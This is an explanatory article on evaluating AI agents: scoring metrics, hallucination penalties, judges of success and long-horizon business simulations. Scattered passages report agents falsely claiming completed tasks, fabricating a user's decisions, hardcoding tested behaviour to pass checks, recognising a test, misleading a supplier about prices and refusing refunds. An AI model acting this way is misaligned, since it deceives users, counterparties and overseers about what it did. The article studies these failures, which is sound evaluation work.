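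Wong and colleagues also found that recall was well below precision in every part of the test. The agents often split a question into too few searches or gave up after one search failed, so they left out more than they made up. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *WideSeek-R1* (2026), a study on training teams of search agents, reports all three measures.

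*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions with shorter answers, some a single item and others a list. It ranks agents by F1, calculated for each question and then averaged, and also sorts the answers into four groups. The table shows the four highest-scoring systems, with all figures in per cent.

| | F1 | Exactly right | Some items missing | All items plus wrong extras | Nothing right |
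|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 81.9 | 66.1 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 79.0 | 65.2 | 12.6 | 8.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.9 | 56.6 | 20.8 | 9.9 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5 | 73.2 | 59.4 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 19.9 |

The leading agent had an F1 of almost 82% but gave exactly the right list only two thirds of the time. The bottom two systems also rank differently on the two measures. GPT-5 was exactly right slightly more often than Gemini 3 Pro, though the difference is within the margin of error. Gemini 3 Pro had the higher F1 because it more often found at least part of the answer.

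Much of the difficulty is knowing when to stop, because an agent can't check on any web page whether its list is complete. In one case GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data, couldn't open it and stopped. Gemini's agent came across the same data, kept searching elsewhere and got part of the answer. Other agents searched for too long and added doubtful items to their lists.

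F1 discourages padding less than one might expect, because adding an item raises the expected score whenever its probability of being correct is more than half the current F1. Let TP be the number of correct items the agent reported, and let N be the total number of items it reported plus the number of correct items that exist, so that F1 = 2 × TP / N. Adding an item that has probability p of being correct changes the expected score to 2 × (TP + p) / (N + 1), which is higher than the current F1 whenever p is greater than TP / N.

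Agent B, with an F1 of 0.60, therefore gains by flagging any file that is more than 30% likely to have a bug. If it flagged ten more files with a 40% chance each, its expected F1 would rise to 0.65, even though about six of the ten new flags would be false. On a question where an agent's F1 is 0.8, the threshold for adding an item is a 40% chance of being right. Adding items below the threshold lowers the expected F1, but the threshold is never above 50%.

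F1 can reward hedging, most clearly on questions with a single answer. Suppose an agent is asked who won the 1994 World Cup and replies "Brazil and Italy". The reply has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.67. An agent that picked one of the two teams by tossing a coin would average 0.5. To avoid rewarding the hedge, Gupta and colleagues count such a reply as a failure.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

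Plain accuracy encourages guessing even more than F1 does. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so even an unlikely guess raises the expected score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason language models still produce hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods. Developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores, so behavior that raises the scores persists. The researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where an agent that admits it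 couldn't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken fix.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, published in *Nature*) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost all the questions and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

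Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The designer picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p × (1 − t) − t × (1 − p), and this simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, 0.75 requires 3 and 0.9 requires 9. (The 2025 paper lists 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which seems to be a slip, and the 2026 version has 3.)

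Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on all 40 of those, it gets 68 right and 32 wrong on average.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Score if it always guesses | Score if it abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 36 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −28 | 60 |
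| 9 | 90% | −220 | 60 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. The less familiar part of the proposal is telling the model the penalty, and doing so in mainstream benchmarks instead of adding another specialist test for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, the benchmark designer's choice of penalty decides the ranking, because a high one favors cautious models and a low one favors bold models. If the question states the penalty, the same model can adjust how cautious it is to suit each one.

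In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule would change what developers adopt. They added a simple safeguard to four leading models of the time, making each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

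Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself, because models with the safeguard also scored higher when the graders applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models. Telling them about the penalty also made them behave better even without the safeguard. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

### Can models follow a stated threshold?

The proposal works as intended only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right and act on that estimate. In the same experiment, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A program that always prints "I don't know" would have scored zero and beaten them, much as the empty agent beat GPT-4o on τ-bench's airline tasks.

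Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models and found that the prompt's wording affected how often they abstained far more than the threshold did. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

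Without the extra line, a higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. For up to 40% of a model's questions, no fixed belief about the answer could explain its decisions across the thresholds. For example, a model might decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. To rule out that the models didn't know how confident to be, Moon gave them the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to submit it. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, they averaged 0.037.

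These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the four frontier models did at least move in the right direction. But larger models can also decline too many questions or too few. Moon cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%, when it should have answered almost any question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty rose, and their average scores fell below zero on the harder benchmarks. Telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference.

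A developer can take the model's confidence as a number and apply the threshold in separate software, rather than rely on the model to decide whether to answer. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers. But the confidence figures need calibrating, so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. When Moon calibrated them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than offering the model the option to abstain.

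Another objection to the rule itself is that users hardly ever state a confidence threshold, so good behaviour under a stated rule may not carry over to ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The rule also treats all wrong answers alike, although a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Finally, it doesn't account for replies such as "I'd guess 1912, but check", which are often the most useful answers.

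### Penalties in training and testing

Several research groups have built the penalty into training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a method called TruthRL deducts one point for each wrong answer, which fixes the threshold at 50%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains a separate model for each penalty, so a developer who wants a different level of caution needs another model. The 2026 study instead trains one model to follow whatever target it receives.

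Training can also reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the true probability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging the threshold penalty over all thresholds produces such a rule.

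Multiplying the points by 1 − t shows why. A correct answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model that states confidence c answers at every threshold below c and abstains at the rest. Its points over those thresholds add up to c − c²/2 if the answer is right and −c²/2 if it is wrong. If the true probability of being right is q, the expected total is q × c − c²/2. This is highest when c = q, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected total. A model that states c = q has an expected total of q²/2, so it still gains by being right more often.

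Evaluators have begun to use the penalties too. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores commercial products that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, so a product raises its expected score by answering only when it is more than 80% confident. The paper departs from the proposal by Kalai and colleagues by leaving the penalty out of the questions, but this lets it measure how often each product declines to answer in the form customers receive. Those customers may not share the 80% threshold, and a company less harmed by wrong answers could reasonably prefer a product that ranks lower.

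## Who should judge whether the agent succeeded?

In their 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig insist on an "objective" performance measure imposed by some outside authority. They rule out asking the agent how well it did, because it may be unable to answer or may fool itself. They add that people fool themselves too, giving the example of "sour grapes", when someone who fails to get something says they never really wanted it.

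A measure of success can be called objective because someone other than the agent applies it, or because it leaves no room for opinion. A lawyer who marks an agent's legal brief is objective only in the first sense, since another lawyer might give it a different mark. A program that looks for a reservation in a database is objective in both senses, although a person had to decide that it should look for the reservation. When an agent reports that "all 40 tests passed", its claim is objective only in the second sense, and anyone with the code can check it.

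The textbook's argument requires an outside judge but doesn't settle whether that should be the user, an expert, another model or a program.

### The agent's own report

Most agents end a task by telling the user what they did, and users often have no other evidence. A false success is a report that the outcome contradicts. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often this happens on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which adds a telecom company to the airline and the shop. Advani used 9,876 published runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark's grader had failed 1,730 of those runs.

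Advani searched the final message of each failed run for claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". Messages with only claims counted as false successes, those with only admissions counted as honest failures, and those with both or neither counted as ambiguous.

| | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
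| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These figures are shares of the failures. A customer who has just read "your refund has been processed" needs a different figure, the share of such messages that are false. If all 1,404 successful airline runs also ended with a claim of success, about 11% of the airline agents' claims were false, compared with under 1% for telecom.

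In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer can check the result independently. That may discourage false claims, or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only such domain and produced only 15 false successes.

False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why the action should have worked when it needed to check the database.

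A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. But every label depends on the benchmark's grader. If the grader wrongly fails a run, as it arguably did when Claude Opus 4.5 found the airline loophole, a truthful "all done" counts as a false success. Sediqin and colleagues partly address this by rerunning the grader on the saved output and comparing the agent's claim with the new result. Rerunning catches a score recorded wrongly, but not a grader that makes the same mistake each time. If they can't rerun the grader, they leave the claim unconfirmed. All five agent set-ups they tested on 108 professional tasks made some confirmed false claims. The researchers note that a false claim doesn't show that the agent knew it was false.

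Advani also looked at AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents run errands in simulated email, payment and music apps. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o. The figure excludes 3,120 runs that stopped without any status, as well as two of the four agent designs, which recorded "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. Those two designs are a fair example of the textbook's agents that cannot answer the question.

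Serious cases seem to be much rarer in everyday coding, at just under 2% of sessions in one large sample. That is a share of all sessions, including the many that went well, so it isn't comparable with the benchmark figures. In one case, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a decision for each one and recorded it as the user's.

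An agent's report is still useful because it shows a reviewer where to look. If the report lists the files the agent changed and the tests it ran, a reviewer can check those claims much faster than they could reconstruct the whole run.

### The user

Users know best what they wanted, including things they never wrote down. They are less able to judge how much an agent helped, because that depends on how the work would have gone without it.

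METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, made that comparison in a trial in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. According to AI Engineer, each developer completed about 16 real issues from their normal work, and METR decided at random for each issue whether they could use AI. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but the work had taken about 20% longer with AI, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

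These were experts judging their own work on code they knew well. But a developer does each issue only once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Random assignment gets around this by comparing the average times for two similar sets of issues, which no individual user can do from memory.

The slowdown may well be out of date, since the tools have improved a great deal. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker and colleagues concluded the following February that its data were unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers were the ones who gained most from it, the trial would underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long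 they had spent on each task. The earlier trial is therefore much better evidence about the reliability of users' impressions than about the effect of AI on programmers today.

Many people have since heard about that result, which may have changed how some of them answer. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR thinks may be because they had the earlier findings in mind. Their caution seems reasonable, but their estimates weren't necessarily right.

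### Staff polls at Anthropic

Some of the largest productivity estimates come from polls of AI companies' own employees. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, whose median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model multiplied their output by 4. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the real number was somewhat lower. By October, the figure in informal polls on the company's Slack had reached 12. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives 12 as the average for staff using the most capable internal model, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes it as the upper end.

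Both articles cover METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The staff's figure measures something different from METR's, so the sixfold gap between them doesn't show that the staff exaggerated.

| | Staff polls | METR's estimate |
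|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How productive an employee is | How fast the company's models improve on well-specified tasks |
| Compared with | The same employee working without AI | The company between March 2024 and October 2025 |
| Result | About 12 times, or up to 12 times | About 2 times |

The comparison period matters because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI during it. The larger difference is that a company's progress doesn't depend only on how fast its employees work. A research project might spend half its time on people's work and half on waiting for computers to train models. If the people become 12 times as fast and the computers stay the same, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its former time, or about 54%, so it moves only 1.85 times as fast. The staff could therefore be right about their own speed even if the company's pace had not quite doubled.

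The polls may still be inaccurate. According to Infobae, METR called them very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't add up to a speed-up of the whole company. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, citing its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing.

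One can also count output instead of asking people about it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that research output didn't necessarily grow as much, since coding is only part of the job. If each line is as good and as concise as before, all his economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and the one about quality is easy to doubt. A count of lines doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it has the same weakness as the weight of dirt in the textbook's example.

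METR's figure relies partly on an index of benchmark scores. After October 2025, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, it may overstate the real improvement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's view that the interviews and surveys fit a doubling of the pace but are hard to interpret.

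METR is an outside judge in the textbook's sense, but the company it was judging had a say in what it could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it stated its main conclusions freely. But readers can't check how the evidence led to those conclusions, so they have to trust METR's judgement more than they would with a public dataset.

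### Human raters and model judges

A rater with no stake in the result avoids some of these problems. The simplest method is a preference vote, in which the rater sees two answers and picks the better one. It works without a rubric, and people often find it easier to compare two essays than to score either out of ten.

The value of a vote depends on what the rater can see and how long they spend looking. GDPval's professionals took over an hour for each comparison. A chatbot user may spend two seconds on a thumbs-up, and can't tell from the reply alone whether a legal citation exists. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. People like being agreed with, so whether they liked a reply is a poor test of whether it was good for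 them.

Evaluators often check raters by how often they agree with one another or with a trusted label. Raw agreement has the same flaw as accuracy when one answer is much more common. In Advani's data, 93% of the runs that were either true or false successes were true ones, so a judge who said "success" every time would be right 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common remedy, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

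kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge who always says "success", observed and chance agreement are both 93%, so kappa is 0. Even a high kappa shows only that two judges give the same answers, which may be wrong if both prefer long replies.

Paying experts to read thousands of runs is expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers that resemble their own. Evaluators can reduce the effect of position by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and can adjust scores for length. It is harder to correct a judge that accepts the agent's claims about its own work.

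Advani tested how well five model judges could tell false successes from true ones. Each judge read a run, said whether the agent had completed the task, and rated its own confidence in that verdict. AUROC measures this ability as the probability that a judge is more suspicious of a randomly chosen false success than of a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

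| Judge | Whole run | Closing message removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | not tested |

None of the judges did much better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini improved noticeably when they could not see the agent's closing message, which fits Advani's explanation that judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion. Giving a judge the full task specification, which the agent hadn't had, helped little, and asking it to work through a checklist didn't help either.

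A simple statistical classifier, trained on the words in runs that the benchmark had already graded, reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Advani recommends using such classifiers to choose which runs a person should review. Reviewing the 10% of runs that the classifier rates most suspicious catches 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model judge.

That last comparison looks unfair to the judge. Multiplying the share of flagged runs by precision and dividing by recall gives the share of false successes in the test data. The classifier's 50% precision implies that about 7% of its test runs were false successes, while the judge's 58% precision implies about 45%. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs would find only 22% of the false successes. The AUROC figures don't depend on this share, so the classifier still appears clearly better, though probably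 not by as much as the recall figures of 72% and 13% suggest.

Advani also reports that model judges scored no higher than 0.54 on AppWorld, but that test required them to separate false successes from honest failures. The agent had failed in both cases, so a judge that correctly marked every run as a failure with equal confidence would score 0.5. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether the judges could recognise failure.

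The classifier has limits too. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. When Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, both the classifier and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. Training an agent against either one might make it better at sounding as if it had finished the task.

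Model judges can do better at narrower jobs. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 six specific questions to answer, and almost all the violations it flagged were real. It may still have missed others, as the judges in Advani's study often did. Those judges are no longer the strongest models available, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

Sediqin and colleagues limit the damage from a mistaken judge by never letting a model decide the result. Models only label pieces of evidence, and fixed rules turn those labels into a verdict. Any label that affects the verdict needs a majority of three votes. Voting helps with random errors, but it doesn't correct a bias that all three judges share, such as a tendency to accept confidently worded claims.

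Anyone using a model judge needs to check it against correct answers for the same kind of task, and these can be scarce. METR (2026) used a model judge to estimate how long work done with a coding agent would have taken without the agent. METR had only 34 known completion times to check the judge's estimates against, and the work came from seven METR staff in a single month. METR warns that the judge may not generalise and that its own estimate of the time saved is probably too high.

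### Programs

A program applies the same check to every run, costs almost nothing to rerun and gives the same result however confident the agent sounds. Few methods are better for checking a booking in a database. But even without the flaws of SWE-bench's tests, a program can pass work that nobody wants to use.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with a full review of the same code. An early-2025 agent attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed some of the agent's work in full and found that none of the reviewed work was ready to merge into the project. The code often worked, but there were problems with its own tests, formatting and general quality.

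Eighteen tasks is a small sample, and the agent is now old. "Not ready to merge" is also a strict standard, because human programmers often have to revise their code after a first review. A fairer comparison would put human and AI changes through the same review without telling the reviewers which were which. Even so, the 38% figure badly overstated the share of tasks that needed no further work from a maintainer.

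Tests can also miss failures that aren't matters of taste. *Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested* describes an agent that had to build a software library, a collection of code for other programs to use. When the agent couldn't consult the grader as it worked, it left the library unfinished, and its score reflected this. When it could consult the grader, it scored nearly perfectly, but it had written the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. A second program that checked for the library exposed the problem. The paper doesn't establish how common this is in other agents, but it shows that a program can catch such a failure if somebody thinks to look for it.

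### Matching the judge to the task

A program should judge results that a computer can check, such as bookings, calculations and file transfers. An expert is the better judge of a legal brief, a nursing plan or code that other people have to maintain, because no one can list in advance everything that would make it bad. METR now scores some of its own long tasks by staff judgement. Users are the best judges of whether they got what they wanted, but a claim about time saved needs a comparison with similar work done without the agent. Once tested on the relevant kind of work, model judges seem most useful for picking out runs that a person should read.

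Few teams can have an expert review every result, but reviewing a sample can correct an automatic score. Suppose an agent attempts 500 programming tasks and passes the automatic tests on 300 of them, or 60%. A maintainer reviews 40 of the passes, chosen at random, and accepts 24, which suggests that about 180 of the 300 are usable. Because tests can reject good work, the maintainer also reviews 20 of the 200 failures and accepts 2, which suggests another 20 usable results. The estimate is then 200 usable results out of 500, or 40% instead of 60%. With only 40 passes reviewed, their 60% acceptance rate could be off by about 15 percentage points, so a team choosing between two similar agents would need a larger sample.

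## Over what period should an agent be measured?

Even a perfect judge has to choose when to measure an agent. An inspector who weighs only the dirt a cleaner removes in the first hour of the day will favour agents that start fast, even if they do little or no work later. Russell and Norvig point out that this also punishes agents that work consistently, so they prefer to measure over a long period, such as one shift or the agent's whole life.

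Suppose agent F cleans 10 squares in its first hour and none after that, while agent S cleans 3 squares an hour for eight hours. F wins 10 to 3 if an inspector leaves after one hour, but S takes the lead in the fourth hour and wins 24 to 10 over the full eight hours. Russell and Norvig note that a measure usually adds up the scores along the way, averages them or takes the highest. An inspector who took the highest hourly score would prefer F however long the agents worked.

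### Episodes and continuing work

An episode is a bounded stretch of activity that evaluators score separately before resetting the environment. In a chess tournament, each game is an episode because the moves in one game have little effect on the next. Moves within a game affect one another, so the player has to think ahead. A continuing task is work with no natural end, such as keeping a building clean or running a shop.

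Russell and Norvig use "episodic" more narrowly, for environments where the agent perceives and acts once per episode and its choice doesn't affect later episodes. Their example is a robot that picks parts off a conveyor belt. A game of chess isn't episodic by that definition.

Most benchmarks for language-model agents are divided into separate episodes, even when the work they represent is ongoing. SWE-bench restores the original code before each new task, so an agent never has to build on its own changes from earlier tasks. Resetting the code makes runs easy to compare and repeat, but it also removes any damage that would have shown up in the next task.

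### Total, discounted and average reward

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* covers three ways of turning a series of rewards into one number. If R₁ is the reward in the first hour, R₂ the reward in the second and so on, they are:

total return = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

discounted return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

average reward = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T) / T, as T grows without limit

The total return suits an episode that ends after T hours. In a continuing task, the total can grow forever, so a machine that cleans 3 squares an hour and one that cleans 4 would both have an infinite total. Discounting keeps the sum finite by multiplying each hour's reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every hour of delay. The average reward per hour also stays finite, and it ranks the second machine higher, at 4 compared with 3.

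Agent S's discounted return over the shift is 3 × (1 − γ⁸) / (1 − γ). Agent F's is 10 for any γ, because it earns everything in the first hour.

| Measure | Agent F | Agent S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over one hour | 10 | 3 | F |
| Total over eight hours | 10 | 24 | S |
| Discounted over eight hours, γ = 0.7 | 10 | 9.4 | F |
| Discounted over eight hours, γ = 0.8 | 10 | 12.5 | S |

The winner changes at a discount factor of about 0.72. At 0.7, S would have to keep cleaning forever just to tie with F, since 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10. Developers often adjust γ to make training work better, but choosing 0.7 also means deciding that no amount of steady work at S's pace is worth more than one very good hour. The discount factor is therefore part of the performance measure, and developers should choose it as deliberately as the points for each square.

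Sometimes there is a natural choice of γ. If the building's owner has a 30% chance of cancelling the job after each hour, S has a 70% chance of working a second hour, a 49% chance of working a third and so on. Its expected total then equals its discounted return with γ = 0.7, and F really is better.

### What an average hides

An average doesn't show how the work was spread over time. A machine that cleans 12 squares in the first hour, 12 in the fifth and none in between averages 3 an hour over the shift, the same as agent S. The 2009 edition of the textbook makes the same point about two cleaners, one that does a mediocre job all the time and one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. Either machine might suit a warehouse that needs a clean floor only at closing time, but the difference would matter in a hospital ward. Staff there could also compare the machines' worst hours, in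 which S cleans 3 squares and the other machine cleans none.

Average reward also ignores everything that happens at the beginning, however bad. A machine that did nothing for a year and then cleaned 3 squares an hour forever would have the same long-run average as one that cleaned 3 an hour from the start.

Sutton and Barto nevertheless prefer average reward for continuing tasks. Part of their argument is that discounting doesn't change how agents rank if one averages the discounted return over every moment of an agent's life. Each reward then counts once at full value, once multiplied by γ, once by γ² and so on, which adds up to 1 / (1 − γ) times its value. This multiplies every agent's average reward by the same number.

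For example, suppose one machine cleans 3 squares every hour and another alternates between 6 and 0. With γ = 0.8, the steady machine has a discounted return of 15 from any hour. The alternating machine has a return of 16.7 if measurement starts in a busy hour and 13.3 if it starts in an idle one, and the average of these is also 15.

But people usually do care about a particular starting moment, the present. A shopkeeper who has to pay rent this month can't average over all the months in which the shop might have opened. If the alternating machine begins with a busy hour, someone who discounts at 0.8 has good reason to prefer it. Average reward seems right for a system that will run for years and whose start matters little. Discounting is better when the work may stop early or when early results are worth more.

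### A simulated year of business

To see whether agents keep working well over long periods, evaluators have given them shops to run. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers on the web, orders by email, sets prices and asks a second agent to restock the machine. The simulation calculates how much customers buy from the price, the weather and the day of the week. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

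Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218 over five runs, compared with $907 for o3-mini. But Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of those runs, while o3-mini did so in four. One person who tried the task for five hours ended with $844. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended, and Sonnet stopped after 102 days.

The runs usually failed because of a small problem. An agent would read that a delivery was due on a certain day, try to restock that morning and get an error because the goods hadn't arrived yet. A person would have waited or checked again. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and the correlation between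 the two dates across models was only 0.17.

The score alone would not have shown what went wrong. The run that ended with the FBI finished with $476, the same amount an agent would have had after paying the fee for 12 days and doing nothing else.

Backlund and Petersson ended each run after 2,000 messages, so an agent that used more messages per day had fewer days to sell anything. *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor from the same company, Andon Labs, fixes the period at one simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. It also makes the business harder, since suppliers may overcharge or go bankrupt, deliveries come late and customers demand refunds. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 did worse because it trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business,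 and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

The best new models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, which the models of early 2025 did not. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 its predecessor Opus 5 made, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). These totals are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make, a figure quoted in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The only person in the original test made far less than that with a similar machine.

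A long simulation also gives an agent more time to notice that it is in one. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth after recognising the test. It recalled from the published paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, it assumed the bankruptcy was staged. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, though the report doesn't establish that its suspicion caused this. If an agent thinks its customers are fake, its score may not reliably predict how it would treat real ones.

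### What happens at the end of the period

When an agent is measured over a fixed period, the rules for the last day affect what it should do earlier. In Vending-Bench 2, stock left unsold at the end of the year counts for nothing. To get the highest score, an agent should therefore let its machine run empty in the last weeks, although an owner who planned to stay in business would want it full.

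Counting the stock at cost causes the opposite problem. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 vending machines to run for 180 simulated days and counted all unexpired stock in the final score. In one run, the Kimi K3 model had 2,158 units in its warehouse of a product it hadn't sold for weeks, and on day 169 it ordered 80 more. Stock lasts at least 30 days after it arrives, so the new units still counted at full cost on day 180. If the test had run a few months longer, they would probably have expired unsold.

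Some behaviour also raises an agent's score only because the period is short. In one Vending-Bench 2 run, Opus 5.5 quoted a new supplier prices that it said its current supplier charged. The current supplier had refused to offer those prices, but the new one matched them. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests. A real shop that did these things for years might lose its suppliers and customers. Andon Labs scores the year's balance, so that damage counts only if it costs the agent money within the year.

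### Do agents improve with practice?

Shi and colleagues compared the growth of agents' assets in days 16 to 45 with their growth in days 136 to 165, leaving out the start-up period. Assets grew more slowly in the later period in 13 of the 15 runs, even though the agents had had more time to learn what customers buy. An evaluation that stopped after 45 days would have overstated the growth that most of these agents could sustain.

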